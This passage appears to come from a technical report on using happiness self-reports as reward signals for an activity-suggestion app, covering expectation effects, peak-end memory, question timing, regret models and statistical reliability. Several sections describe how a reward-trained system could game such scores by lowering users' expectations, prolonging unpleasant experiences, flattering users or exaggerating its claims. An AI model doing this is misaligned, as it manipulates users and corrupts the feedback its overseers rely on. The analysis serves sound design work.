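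Rutledge and colleagues point out that an airline could in theory use this. Before announcing a one-hour delay, it could tell passengers that there is a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour counts as −1, the warning has an expected value of −3, and the announcement is then a pleasant surprise of +2. Ignoring forgetting, the total is 0.35 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.55. Without the warning, passengers who expected to leave on time get −0.8. A machine rewarded for the passengers' mood after the announcement would therefore learn to give the warning first.

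The researchers repeated the experiment on phones with 18,420 players and found the same pattern of weights. But the phone data are only weak evidence that expectations matter. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed them, a model that used only accumulated rewards fitted almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.60. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so surprise and reward were nearly the same.

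A smaller experiment with 21 people separates them better, because the researchers hid the outcome of half the gambles. A higher expected value made people happier when they never saw the outcome. When they did see it, their happiness rose with the amount they won and fell with the amount they had expected.

The form of the equation is less certain. In a task where people had to learn their chances of winning, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* found that happiness followed surprise about whether they won more closely than surprise about how much they won. A model with terms only for wins and losses did about as well as the best model that included expectations.

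People also differ in how strongly their mood reacts to surprises. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted almost the same equation to new groups of gamblers. It explained 64 to 69 percent of the variation in mood among people from the general population and 47 percent among patients with mood disorders. Surprises had less effect on the mood of people with more depressive traits. In the general population, they had more effect on the mood of people with more anxious traits, although this correlation was small (between 0.02 and 0.14). The same pleasant evening may therefore raise the score less for a depressed user, for whom the app's advice may matter most.

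### Happiness as a response to news

Gambles last seconds, but Kimball and Willis apply a similar idea to whole lives. They propose that

felt happiness = baseline mood + elation,

where elation is a short-lived response to recent news about lifetime utility. By lifetime utility they mean how far people get what they would choose, over their whole life and even after it. Baseline mood depends on such things as genes, sleep, exercise, time with friends and how pleasant the current activity is.

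Suppose Maria learns that she has a better job, starting in three months. Her elation peaks that day and fades before she starts work. A year later, her mood is higher only if the job has changed her sleep, the people she spends time with or her daily tasks. An app that compared her mood before and after might assign the job no value, even though she would refuse to give it up.

This fading is known as hedonic adaptation. Economists who equate felt happiness with the utility of the present moment would say that the job soon stopped benefiting Maria. Kimball and Willis reply that people knowingly give up good moods for other goals, such as accepting a long commute so that their children can attend a better school. They would call the choice a mistake only if the commuters regretted it, or wanted to change it once they had seen the evidence. Regret alone could miss some mistakes, because people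 who forget how unpleasant the drive was won't regret it. Showing commuters the evidence would avoid this problem, and would be fairer than assuming that they care only about mood.

Daswani and Leike give a more formal version. They define happiness for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, and then compare the definition with human data. The agent's happiness is

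rₜ + γV̂(after) − V̂(before),

where rₜ is the latest reward, V̂ is the agent's own estimate of its discounted future rewards, and γ is now a discount factor. This quantity is the temporal-difference error, which many learning programs use to correct their estimates. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with fully accurate beliefs has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad its life is. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows it will get a reward of 6 every evening has a V̂ of 60, so its happiness is 6 + 54 − 60 = 0. If it knows the reward will be 2 every evening, its V̂ is 20 and its happiness is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0. We therefore couldn't tell from these scores which life is better, no matter how many we collected.

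The agent can have positive happiness because it is lucky or because it is pessimistic. The effect of luck averages out, but the effect of pessimism may not. If the agent gets a reward of 6 every evening but keeps its estimate V̂ at 20, its happiness is 6 + 18 − 20 = 4 every time. Pessimism can also reduce the agent's reward. In another of the paper's examples, one option gives a reward of −1 at first and then 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never tries this option, so its reward stays at zero.

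The theorem does not fit human scores exactly, since people's averages differ and most are above the middle of the scale. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that their definition doesn't explain people's different baselines. Kimball and Willis's account includes a baseline mood that allows for these differences, so it is more useful for interpreting a survey.

Kimball and Willis also argue that if happiness were only elation, maximising it would be essentially the same as maximising lifetime utility. From a given starting point, the largest total rise leads to the highest level. This holds when a person's starting expectations are fixed, but a machine that can lower those expectations can also produce a large rise by doing so.

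### Correcting for expectations

Suppose Maria's score follows the rule

happiness = 5 + 0.2 × reward + 0.8 × (reward − expected),

where the reward is how good the evening really was for her. A walk has a reward of 6 and she expected 4, so she enters 5 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 7.8. Dinner with a friend has a reward of 8 and she expected 8, so she enters 5 + 1.6 + 0 = 6.6. A reward function fitted to her scores prefers the walk, although the dinner was better by 2 points.

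The same rule makes lasting improvements look small. If every evening becomes 1 point better, Maria's score rises by 1 at first, but the gain shrinks to 0.2 once she expects the improvement. Lowering her expectations by 1 point raises the score by 0.8, four times the lasting gain. The app could do this by telling her that every suggestion will probably be rather dull.

To correct the score, the app can ask Maria beforehand how good she expects the evening to be. The rule simplifies to 5 + reward − 0.8 × expected, so adding back 0.8 × expected removes the effect of her expectations. The walk then gets 7.8 + 3.2 = 11 and the dinner gets 6.6 + 6.4 = 13, which is the right order and difference. The app also no longer gains by lowering her expectations.

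The engineer has to estimate the 0.8, and a simple regression of scores on expectations may get it badly wrong because people expect more from evenings that will be better. If Maria's forecasts were always right, her score would be 5 + 0.2 × expected, and high expectations would seem to make her happier. A better method is to change expectations at random, for instance by giving some users a plain description of a walk and others a warmer but equally truthful one. If the warmer description raises expectations by 1 point and lowers scores by 0.8, the correction is 0.8. This assumes that the description affects the score only through expectations, which could be false if a warm description also helps people enjoy the walk.

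Expectations should come from the users. *Happiness Dynamics, Reference Dependence, and Motivated Beliefs in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Kimball, Raymond and colleagues, 2024) found that people's own beliefs about who would win affected their happiness after the result more than the objective odds did. The effect was also nonlinear, in a way that fits a special aversion to disappointment. A single coefficient such as 0.8 is therefore an approximation, and it may fit depressed or anxious users less well.

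Whether to correct the score depends on what it is for. An engineer who wants to know how good the outcome was by Maria's own preferences should remove the effect of surprise. An engineer who cares about how she feels has a reason to keep it, because the pleasure of a surprise is real. But then the app should also ask about her mood while she is waiting. With the weights from the gambling experiment, lowering an expectation by 1 reduces happiness by 0.35 during the wait and raises it by a net 0.45 after the outcome, so an app that asks only afterwards would record only the increase.

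### "Did this help?"

A reward function needs the effect of an action. To say whether something helped, people have to estimate that effect by comparing how they feel with how they would have felt otherwise, which they never experience. People who improve after taking advice may credit the advice, even if they would have improved without it. In the StayWell trial, all three groups improved, including the one that got no tips.

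*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) provides a good test because it reports both this kind of rating and separate measures of well-being. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships and receive advice, while the others chatted about their hobbies.

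Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 60 percent of that group said they had followed them. The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher than those who hadn't (1.00 in the advice group and 0.98 in the hobby group).

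The researchers combined ten well-being questionnaires into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who got advice on a serious personal problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than people who chatted about hobbies, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Even so, people in both groups who followed the chatbot's suggestions reported that doing so had made them feel better.

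A system trained on these ratings would get about an extra point whenever a user followed its advice, whatever the advice was. Training would then favor suggestions that people readily follow, such as drinking a glass of water, over harder ones that might do more good. The system might also learn to flatter, since an exploratory analysis found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more.

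The one-point gap has several possible explanations. People who followed no advice may have given a low rating because the question didn't apply to them. The researchers did not assign anyone to follow or ignore the advice, and relied on participants to report which they had done. Followers also improved more on the well-being questionnaires, in both groups. Acting on advice may help people whatever its subject, or motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

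The trial also doesn't show that the conversations were useless, because it had no group without a chatbot. The ratings did pick up something: when the chatbot had personal information about the user, people who followed its advice rated it slightly higher, and well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher (by 0.05). Still, the ratings did not show that the two groups had been equally well off without the advice, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

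### Matching the question to the purpose

If the app's purpose is to make evenings feel better, it should ask about mood over a short, named period. "How happy did you feel yesterday evening?" is better than "How happy are you?" because users are more likely to think of the same period. This is the most suitable of the four questions for a choice between a walk and television. The app should also record what users expected.

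Life satisfaction scores are a suitable reward for decisions that change much of a person's life for a long time, such as moving to another city. They are a poor reward for a single suggestion, but a useful check on an app that learns from mood scores. If mood scores rise for a year while life satisfaction falls, the app may be improving users' evenings while harming something they care about more.

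Asking about satisfaction with one thing works best when the engineer can change that thing and little else, such as the route of a walk or the length of a message. Kimball and Willis argue that people can readily judge one aspect of life while holding the others constant. These judgements add up to a total only if the aspects don't affect each other. Maria may be very satisfied with a late film but worse off the next day because she lost sleep, so a system that learns from her satisfaction with films also needs to ask about her sleep.

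To learn what Maria wants rather than what feels good, the app could measure how far her mood jumps when she hears news. According to Kimball and Willis, a larger jump means that the news matters more to her lifetime utility. This works only if the news is a real surprise and the app measures her mood soon afterward. The jump shows how much a change matters to her but doesn't measure how well her life is going overall.

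Asking "Did this help?" is useful for finding suggestions that people dislike or can't carry out, and for prompting them to explain why. To find out whether a suggestion works, the app should assign it at random and ask everyone, including those who didn't get it, the same question about their mood. Comparing the groups' answers then shows whether the suggestion helped, so users don't have to guess how their evening would have gone without it.

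## Choosing when to ask: momentary reports and memory

The question "How happy did you feel yesterday evening?" covers a short period, but Maria still has to answer it from memory. Her app could instead ask her several times during the evening, or wait until the end of the month. The timing can change which evenings get higher scores, and therefore what the app learns to suggest.

### Three ways to ask

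In experience sampling, people answer prompts during daily life about how they feel and what they are doing. The prompts can come at random times or when a particular event occurs. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* describes a study of 626 people that used both. Seven prompts a day came at random times, and others came when a Fitbit detected 20 minutes of unbroken sitting or 5 minutes of walking. Maria's app could ask about a walk in the same way, while she is still outside, so she wouldn't have to remember later how she felt.

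The drawback is the number of interruptions. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* summarises a review of 477 articles, which found that most studies send six prompts a day for a week. m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research* reports that people answer about 79 percent of prompts on average, but this varies a lot between studies. Participants in the Fitbit study received 11.5 prompts a day and answered 63 percent of them. They answered fewer at weekends and later in the day, when answers would be most useful to Maria's app. Prompts also miss short events. Six random prompts over 15 waking hours average one every 150 minutes, so a 20-minute quarrel has only a 13 percent chance of coinciding with one.

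Day reconstruction replaces the prompts with a single session the next day. *As cold as a fish?* explains that people first write a private diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes such as breakfast or commuting and noting when each began and ended. They then rate how they felt in each episode. Writing the diary first helps them recall the dull stretches as well as the memorable ones. The method also works on a large scale. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports using a shortened version in interviews with 47,222 adults in seven countries.

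The start and end times are especially useful for reward learning because they let an engineer weight each rating by the episode's length. Suppose Maria spent 45 minutes at dinner (rated 6), 30 minutes on a tense phone call (rated 3) and 60 minutes walking (rated 8). Her average for the evening is then (45 × 6 + 30 × 3 + 60 × 8) / 135 ≈ 6.2.

The easiest method is to ask a single question afterwards about a whole evening, week or month. Asking later also gives consequences time to appear, as in the trial of GPT-4o's personal advice, which followed people up after two to three weeks. But people then have to reduce the whole period to one number, and they don't seem to do this by adding up how they felt at each moment.

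### How people condense an episode

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the researchers slowly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Throughout both trials, the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average ratings at 60 seconds were almost the same (8.4 and 8.3), and they fell by 2.7 points during the last 30 seconds of the long trial.

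The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 picked the long one, even though the short one involved less pain. The sample is small, and about 16 would have picked the long trial if all had chosen at random. The result is more convincing because 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points at the end chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

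On average, the students correctly judged which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments correlated only weakly with their choice (0.16). Their choice correlated much more strongly with which trial they remembered as causing more discomfort overall (0.80), and most of them remembered this incorrectly.

Kahneman and his co-workers explain such results with the peak–end rule, by which people rate a past episode close to the average of its most intense and last moments. The rule implies duration neglect, which means that an episode's length has little effect on how people rate it afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found the same neglect with pleasant and unpleasant film clips, even though one version of each clip was three times as long as the other.

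Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people thought it would be. They also doubt that a student 60 seconds into the trial would choose another 30 seconds in slowly warming water over a dry towel. The same person might therefore choose the short trial in the moment and the long one from memory.

### Recalled scores in a reward function

Reward learning usually treats the value of an episode as the sum of the values of its moments. For two episodes of discomfort, the next table compares this sum with what people would recall under the peak–end rule.

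| Discomfort at each moment | Sum | Average | Peak–end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 5, 3 | 24 | 6 | 5.5 |

The longer episode includes all the discomfort of the shorter one and adds some more, yet people would recall it as milder. A reward function fitted to recalled scores would therefore rate it higher, and a machine trained on that function would learn to add mild discomfort to the end of bad experiences. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raised this as a moral problem for doctors, who can sometimes make a procedure end less painfully by prolonging it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replied that the experiments pose no serious dilemma. Whether or not the dilemma is serious, a doctor can consider it before acting, but a machine that maximises recalled scores would prolong the procedure.

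This mistake comes from ignoring duration rather than from the peak–end rule, since a person who recalled the plain average would also make it (6 against 8). If Maria's app always asks about a period of the same length, such as six to ten in the evening, the average and the sum rank her evenings in the same order. Extra weight on peaks and endings could still distort the ranking. Moods of 7, 7, 7 and 7 add up to more than moods of 4, 4, 5 and 9 (28 against 22). Under the peak–end rule, though, Maria would recall the second evening as better (9 against 7), so the app would learn to save something nice for the end of the evening.

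Adding up momentary mood scores from 0 to 10 favors longer experiences, because no score is negative, so even a miserable hour can't lower the sum. Four hours at a mood of 3 would beat one hour at a mood of 10. The engineer can avoid this by comparing equal stretches of time, including whatever people did after the shorter experience ended. In the cold-water experiment, this means counting the 30 seconds after the short trial, when the student's hand was dry.

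### Evidence from hospitals and daily life

An early study by Redelmeier and Kahneman provides a more realistic test, using patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later judged the total pain of the procedure. Their judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as particularly unpleasant.

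Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one that ended with the doctor leaving the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 on a ten-point scale with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the ordinary one. Patients who had the modified procedure also gave the whole experience a lower discomfort rating afterwards (4.4 against 4.9).

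This is good evidence that endings affect memory, but it doesn't show that patients prefer more pain. The modified procedure took less than a minute longer on average. Average pain multiplied by average duration was about the same for both groups (97 and 99), so the patients with the better memories had not suffered more. Remembered pain also correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and only weakly with duration (0.10).

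Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from this literature. Peaks and ends together correlated at 0.58 with people's later ratings, and duration had almost no effect. They see this as strong support for the peak–end rule, but the plain average predicted the ratings about as well, probably because an episode with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high average too. Duration neglect therefore seems well established, but it is less clear how much extra weight people give to peaks and endings.

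In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared 131,575 momentary reports that 1,889 people made in daily life with their later judgements of the same period. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on the later judgements, but this depended on whether the later question was general or specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week. An engineer may therefore be able to reduce the bias by rewording the question.

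Recall can also be fairly accurate. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, people's memories of their feelings over a week correlated at 0.91 (for positive feelings) and 0.85 (for negative feelings) with the average of their momentary reports. But these figures compare different people, so they mean that people who had a better week than others generally remembered it that way. Maria's app needs to compare her own evenings, and she could misremember which were better even if she correctly remembers being happier than most users.

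An app should also avoid mixing momentary and end-of-day reports. *Real-time Symptom Assessment in Patients With Endometriosis* reports that 19 patients rated their pain 4.3 on average at the end of the day, although their momentary reports averaged 3.3 and peaked at 4.8. With so few patients, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, if Maria's app asked about a walk while she was walking and about television at bedtime, it could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between activities.

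### Remembering whether life has improved

Some surveys ask people whether they feel better than they used to, which requires them to remember how they felt before. Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, checked such answers against ratings people had given at the time. In the British Household Panel Survey, 20,269 people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 every year and also said whether they were more satisfied than a year before, less satisfied, or about the same. Their answers matched the change in their ratings a little less than half the time. In about 17 percent of answers, people reported an improvement that their ratings didn't show, and in about 8 percent they reported a decline that their ratings didn't show.

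The errors depended on how satisfied people currently were. Among those who rated their life a 6, 23 percent claimed an improvement that their scores did not show, while only 3 percent claimed a decline that their scores did not show. Dissatisfied people tended to make the opposite mistake. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, the published version of the study, covers more than 60,000 adults in four countries and finds the same asymmetry. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* explains that 11,056 Germans picked which of nine line graphs best fitted their past decade. Their choices broadly agreed with their old scores, but people who were satisfied when asked were more likely to pick a graph of continuous improvement.

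Prati and Senik treat the recorded scores as the truth, which is open to question. Someone whose satisfaction rises from 5.1 to 5.4 enters a 5 both times but is right to report an improvement. Prati and Senik reply that rounding should hide about as many declines as improvements, so it can't explain why people report more improvements than declines. People's standards may also change, so that a 6 this year stands for a better life than a 6 did last year, in which case their memory could be right and the scores misleading.

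"Do you feel better than last month?" is a bad source of reward, because anything that cheers a person up just before they are asked could count as a month of progress. Asking how they feel now and subtracting the score they gave a month ago is safer.

### When memory is the better guide

People's memory of an experience seems to predict what they will do next better than their experience at the time. Redelmeier and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 5.3 years after the colonoscopy. Of the patients who ranked it worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45 percent came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it least bad. The pain they reported during the procedure didn't predict whether they came back.

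An engineer who wants to estimate decision utility therefore has a reason to use remembered scores. A flattering memory may even benefit the patient, because colonoscopy can prevent cancer deaths only if people are willing to have it. However, 53 percent of patients returned after the modified procedure, with its milder ending, and 48 percent after the ordinary one, a small difference that could be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history and diagnosis.

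The argument from behaviour is weak for experienced utility. An amnesiac patient with two toasters, one of which gives shocks, would happily use the faulty one again, because the patient forgets the shocks even though they hurt each time.

A better argument for memory is that it lets people judge what an experience led to. Maria's phone call with her sister was tense, and experience sampling would have recorded a bad half hour. A week later, she can take into account that they are speaking again. She may overrate the call because it ended well, but in this case the ending is the important part.

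### Summed reward or regret

How the engineer interprets Maria's answers matters as much as when she gives them. Suppose her mood was 4 at two points during the evening of the phone call and 6 at two points during an evening of television, but she reports that the evening with the call was better. A model that assumes she is adding up moments has to give the call a higher reward than television, so the app will keep suggesting long calls to her sister after the argument is over. A model that also accounts for the situation each evening left her in can represent the call as unpleasant but worth making once.

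Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two such assumptions. Their data are people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Most systems that learn from such choices use the Bradley–Terry model and take the sum of rewards within each clip as its utility. Knox and colleagues use regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable effects,

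regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the highest total reward that is still possible from situation s onwards. The clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

In one example, a car speeds towards a wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −5, the sum of rewards favours the first clip (0 against −5), because the crash hasn't happened yet. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second clip starts in a situation where a scrape is the best possible outcome, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

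Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of streets. They taught people the rules and payoffs, and 50 people who had understood them made a total of 1,812 choices between clips. The regret model predicted these choices somewhat better than the summed reward model, but neither predicted them very well. On average, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for summed reward and 50 percent for guessing.

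The researchers also used the choices to learn reward functions. With a few dozen choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The assumption about what people are judging therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, as they are when an app learns from one person's ratings.

More data does not always help. Under the summed-reward model, adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged. But if the reward for each step was originally -1, it is now 1, and the best policy is to drive around forever without reaching the destination. Under the regret model, people's choices contain enough information to rule out the changed reward.

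The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is harder when judging how Maria spends her evenings than when judging how a van moves on a grid. In its general form, the model also disregards luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Luck does affect happiness scores. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the researchers ask. For example, researchers could ask Maria "How do you feel now?" to learn about the outcome, or "Was it a good idea to go for a walk?" to have her judge the decision.

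### Feedback after the consequences

People who consider the future when giving feedback can be misled about it, as the simulated customers were in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues. The hindsight method helps by showing customers a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The simulation may contain errors, but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

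In the study with human participants, 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return the product.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Buyers who returned the product |
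|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal early ratings, although one was much more useful than the other. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the early ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. An engineer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight method. The hindsight method also raised true utility in simulations where the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

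Shopping is an easy case because the outcome is a matter of fact. A simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution using only the product list. To simulate the outcome of Maria's walk, it would have to predict how she will feel afterwards, which is what the app is trying to learn from her scores. For happiness scores, simulated hindsight is probably most useful for catching factual errors, such as a suggestion to visit a swimming pool that is closed.

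Otherwise the app has to wait for real consequences. The StayWell algorithm did this on a small scale by learning from mood ratings three hours after each tip, and researchers have proposed surveys days or weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. But the effect of a suggestion may fade while everything else in the person's life keeps affecting the score. If a walk raises Maria's mood by 1 point and the effect halves every day, only an eighth of a point is left after three days. The app would need 64 times as many ratings to detect it, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect's size.

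The right delay therefore depends on the suggestion. An hour or two is enough for a walk, while a difficult phone call may need a week. If the right delay is unclear, the app can ask about some evenings twice, once at the time and once a week later. Where the two scores differ, as they would for Maria's call with her sister, someone has to decide whether the app should improve how her evenings feel or how she judges them afterwards.

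## Allowing for noise and missing answers

Two scores for the same evening can also differ when nothing has changed. If the app asked Maria about her walk at nine o'clock and again ten minutes later, she might enter a 7 and then a 6. Part of this noise is random and averages out over many scores. The rest depends on things like the previous question, the weather or which users reply, and collecting more scores doesn't remove it.

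### How reliable a score is

The usual model splits an answer y into a true value T and a random error e that averages zero, so y = T + e. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

If users' scores have a standard deviation of 2, their variance is 4. With a reliability of 0.6, real differences account for 2.4 of this and noise for 1.6, so a typical error is about 1.3 points (the square root of 1.6).

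Nobody can observe the true value T, so researchers ask the same people the same question twice. If the true values stay the same and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect, which is positive feelings minus negative ones, weighted by how long they lasted.

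Later estimates for life satisfaction are somewhat higher. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, surveyed 3,938 American adults twice, 27 days apart on average. Two single-question measures of life satisfaction had correlations of 0.67 and 0.74 between the surveys. The correlations were lower for happiness yesterday (0.57) and anxiety yesterday (0.45), partly because the surveys asked about different days, which may really have felt different.

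Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a study in which people rated their life satisfaction twice during a one-hour interview. The two ratings correlated at only 0.62, even though little can change in a person's life in an hour and people could have remembered their first answer. Lucas also reports estimates of 0.67 and about 0.75 from long-running surveys, which make it possible to separate lasting differences from momentary ones.

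All these figures come from comparing people with one another, but Maria's app has to compare her own evenings. Suppose the total variance in scores is 4, of which 2.4 comes from lasting differences between users, 0.6 from real changes from evening to evening, and 1 from noise. The reliability across all scores is then (2.4 + 0.6) / 4, or 0.75. Among Maria's own scores it is only 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38, because lasting differences between users don't add to the variance in one person's scores.

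Averaging repeated answers raises reliability. If a single answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.6, averaging two answers gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging four gives 0.86. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably not true of answers from a single sitting. Kapteyn and colleagues also used a scale of five statements about life satisfaction, whose individual correlations averaged 0.69. The formula would give 0.92 for the average of the five, but the actual figure was 0.79. Ratings of four different walks are therefore likely to be more informative than answers to four similar questions about one walk.

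The answer format matters too. When Kapteyn and colleagues asked about the previous day's happiness as a yes-or-no question, the correlation was 0.36, compared with about 0.5 for scales with five or seven points. This is a reason not to convert ratings to 0 or 1, which the recommender for socially anxious people did. The five-point question took about 8 seconds to answer and the seven-point one about 17, so the two extra points may not be worth the time.

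### Random noise in a regression

Random noise in the score that a regression predicts makes the estimates from a linear fit less certain but does not bias them. Some walks get ratings that are too high and others get ratings that are too low, but the errors cancel on average. With a reliability of 0.6, an average score needs about 1.7 (1/0.6) times as many ratings to be as precise as it would be without noise.

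This reassurance doesn't extend to the Bradley–Terry model, because it is not linear. Suppose walks are always 1 point better than television. If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the walk gets the higher rating in 76 percent of comparisons and the fitted utility gap is 1.15. If the standard deviation is 2, the walk gets the higher rating in 64 percent and the gap is 0.57. The model still ranks walks above television, but users who answer carelessly will seem to care less about the difference.

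Noise in a score that the regression uses as a predictor shrinks its coefficient. With one predictor and independent errors,

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × reliability

In the earlier example, a walk had a reward of 9.8 − 0.5 × tension, and television had 5.1. If tension reports have a reliability of 0.6 and an average of 6, the fitted formula for a walk becomes 8.6 − 0.3 × tension. For someone who reports a tension of 10, the predicted score for a walk is then 5.6 instead of 4.8, so the app suggests a walk rather than television.

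This is the better suggestion. People who report a 10 have an average true tension of 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4, since some have overstated it, and a walk at that level does earn 5.6. The smaller coefficient causes trouble if the app later measures tension more accurately, or if somebody reads it as the effect of tension itself. In either case, the engineer can recover the original −0.5 by dividing −0.3 by the reliability, 0.6.

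Krueger and Schkade made a similar adjustment to the correlations between income, mood and life satisfaction. With reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.64, two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.61 (the square root of 0.59 × 0.64). A modest correlation between two happiness scores is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

A noisy predictor is more harmful when the engineer needs it to correct for confounding. In the example of 200 distressed evenings, distraction averaged 5.0 and a friend's help 6.5 after adjusting for severity. If users report severity wrongly on one evening in five, the same correction gives 5.9 for distraction and 5.8 for a friend's help, so the app would again suggest distraction, the worse option. This happens because many evenings recorded as mild were really severe, and users mostly spent those with a friend.

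### Why the best option looks too good

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose ten activities are equally good, with a true average score of 6. The app has 25 ratings of each, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of each average is 2/√25 = 0.4, so some activities will average about 5.6 and others about 6.4 by chance. The app picks the activity with the highest average. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen activity's measured average will typically exceed its true value by 1.54 × 0.4, or about 0.6 points.

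The app would report an average of 6.6 for the top-rated activity, but users who followed the suggestion would still rate it 6 on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It gets worse with more options, since the top-rated of a hundred equally good activities would appear a full point better than it is. An app that picks a separate winner for each situation repeats the error in each one, usually with fewer ratings.

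Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each average towards the overall mean. The share of the difference to keep is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the options' true values and SE is the standard error. This is the reliability formula again, applied to averages of options instead of answers from people. If the true spread is 0.3, the share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so the engineer keeps 36 percent of each difference from the mean. An activity that averages 6.6 gets an estimate of 6 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 6.2.

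The engineer can estimate τ² by subtracting SE² from the variance of the observed averages. If that variance is 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If all ten activities were equally good, the variance would be about 0.16, so the estimate of τ² would be about zero and the right estimate for every activity would be 6. With only ten activities, the estimate of τ² is rather uncertain.

Shrinkage changes the size of the differences between options, and when the options have unequal numbers of ratings, it can also change their order. Suppose pottery averages 6.9 from 4 ratings and swimming averages 6.5 from 100. Their standard errors are 1 and 0.2, so the engineer keeps 8 percent of pottery's difference from the mean and 69 percent of swimming's. Pottery falls to 6.1 and swimming to 6.3. Without shrinkage, the app would tend to favour options with few ratings, because their averages are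 more likely to be high by chance.

Another remedy is to choose the top-rated activity using one set of ratings and estimate its value using a new set. The new ratings didn't affect the choice, so their average is unbiased, but the chosen activity may still not be the best one.

### Mood and weather

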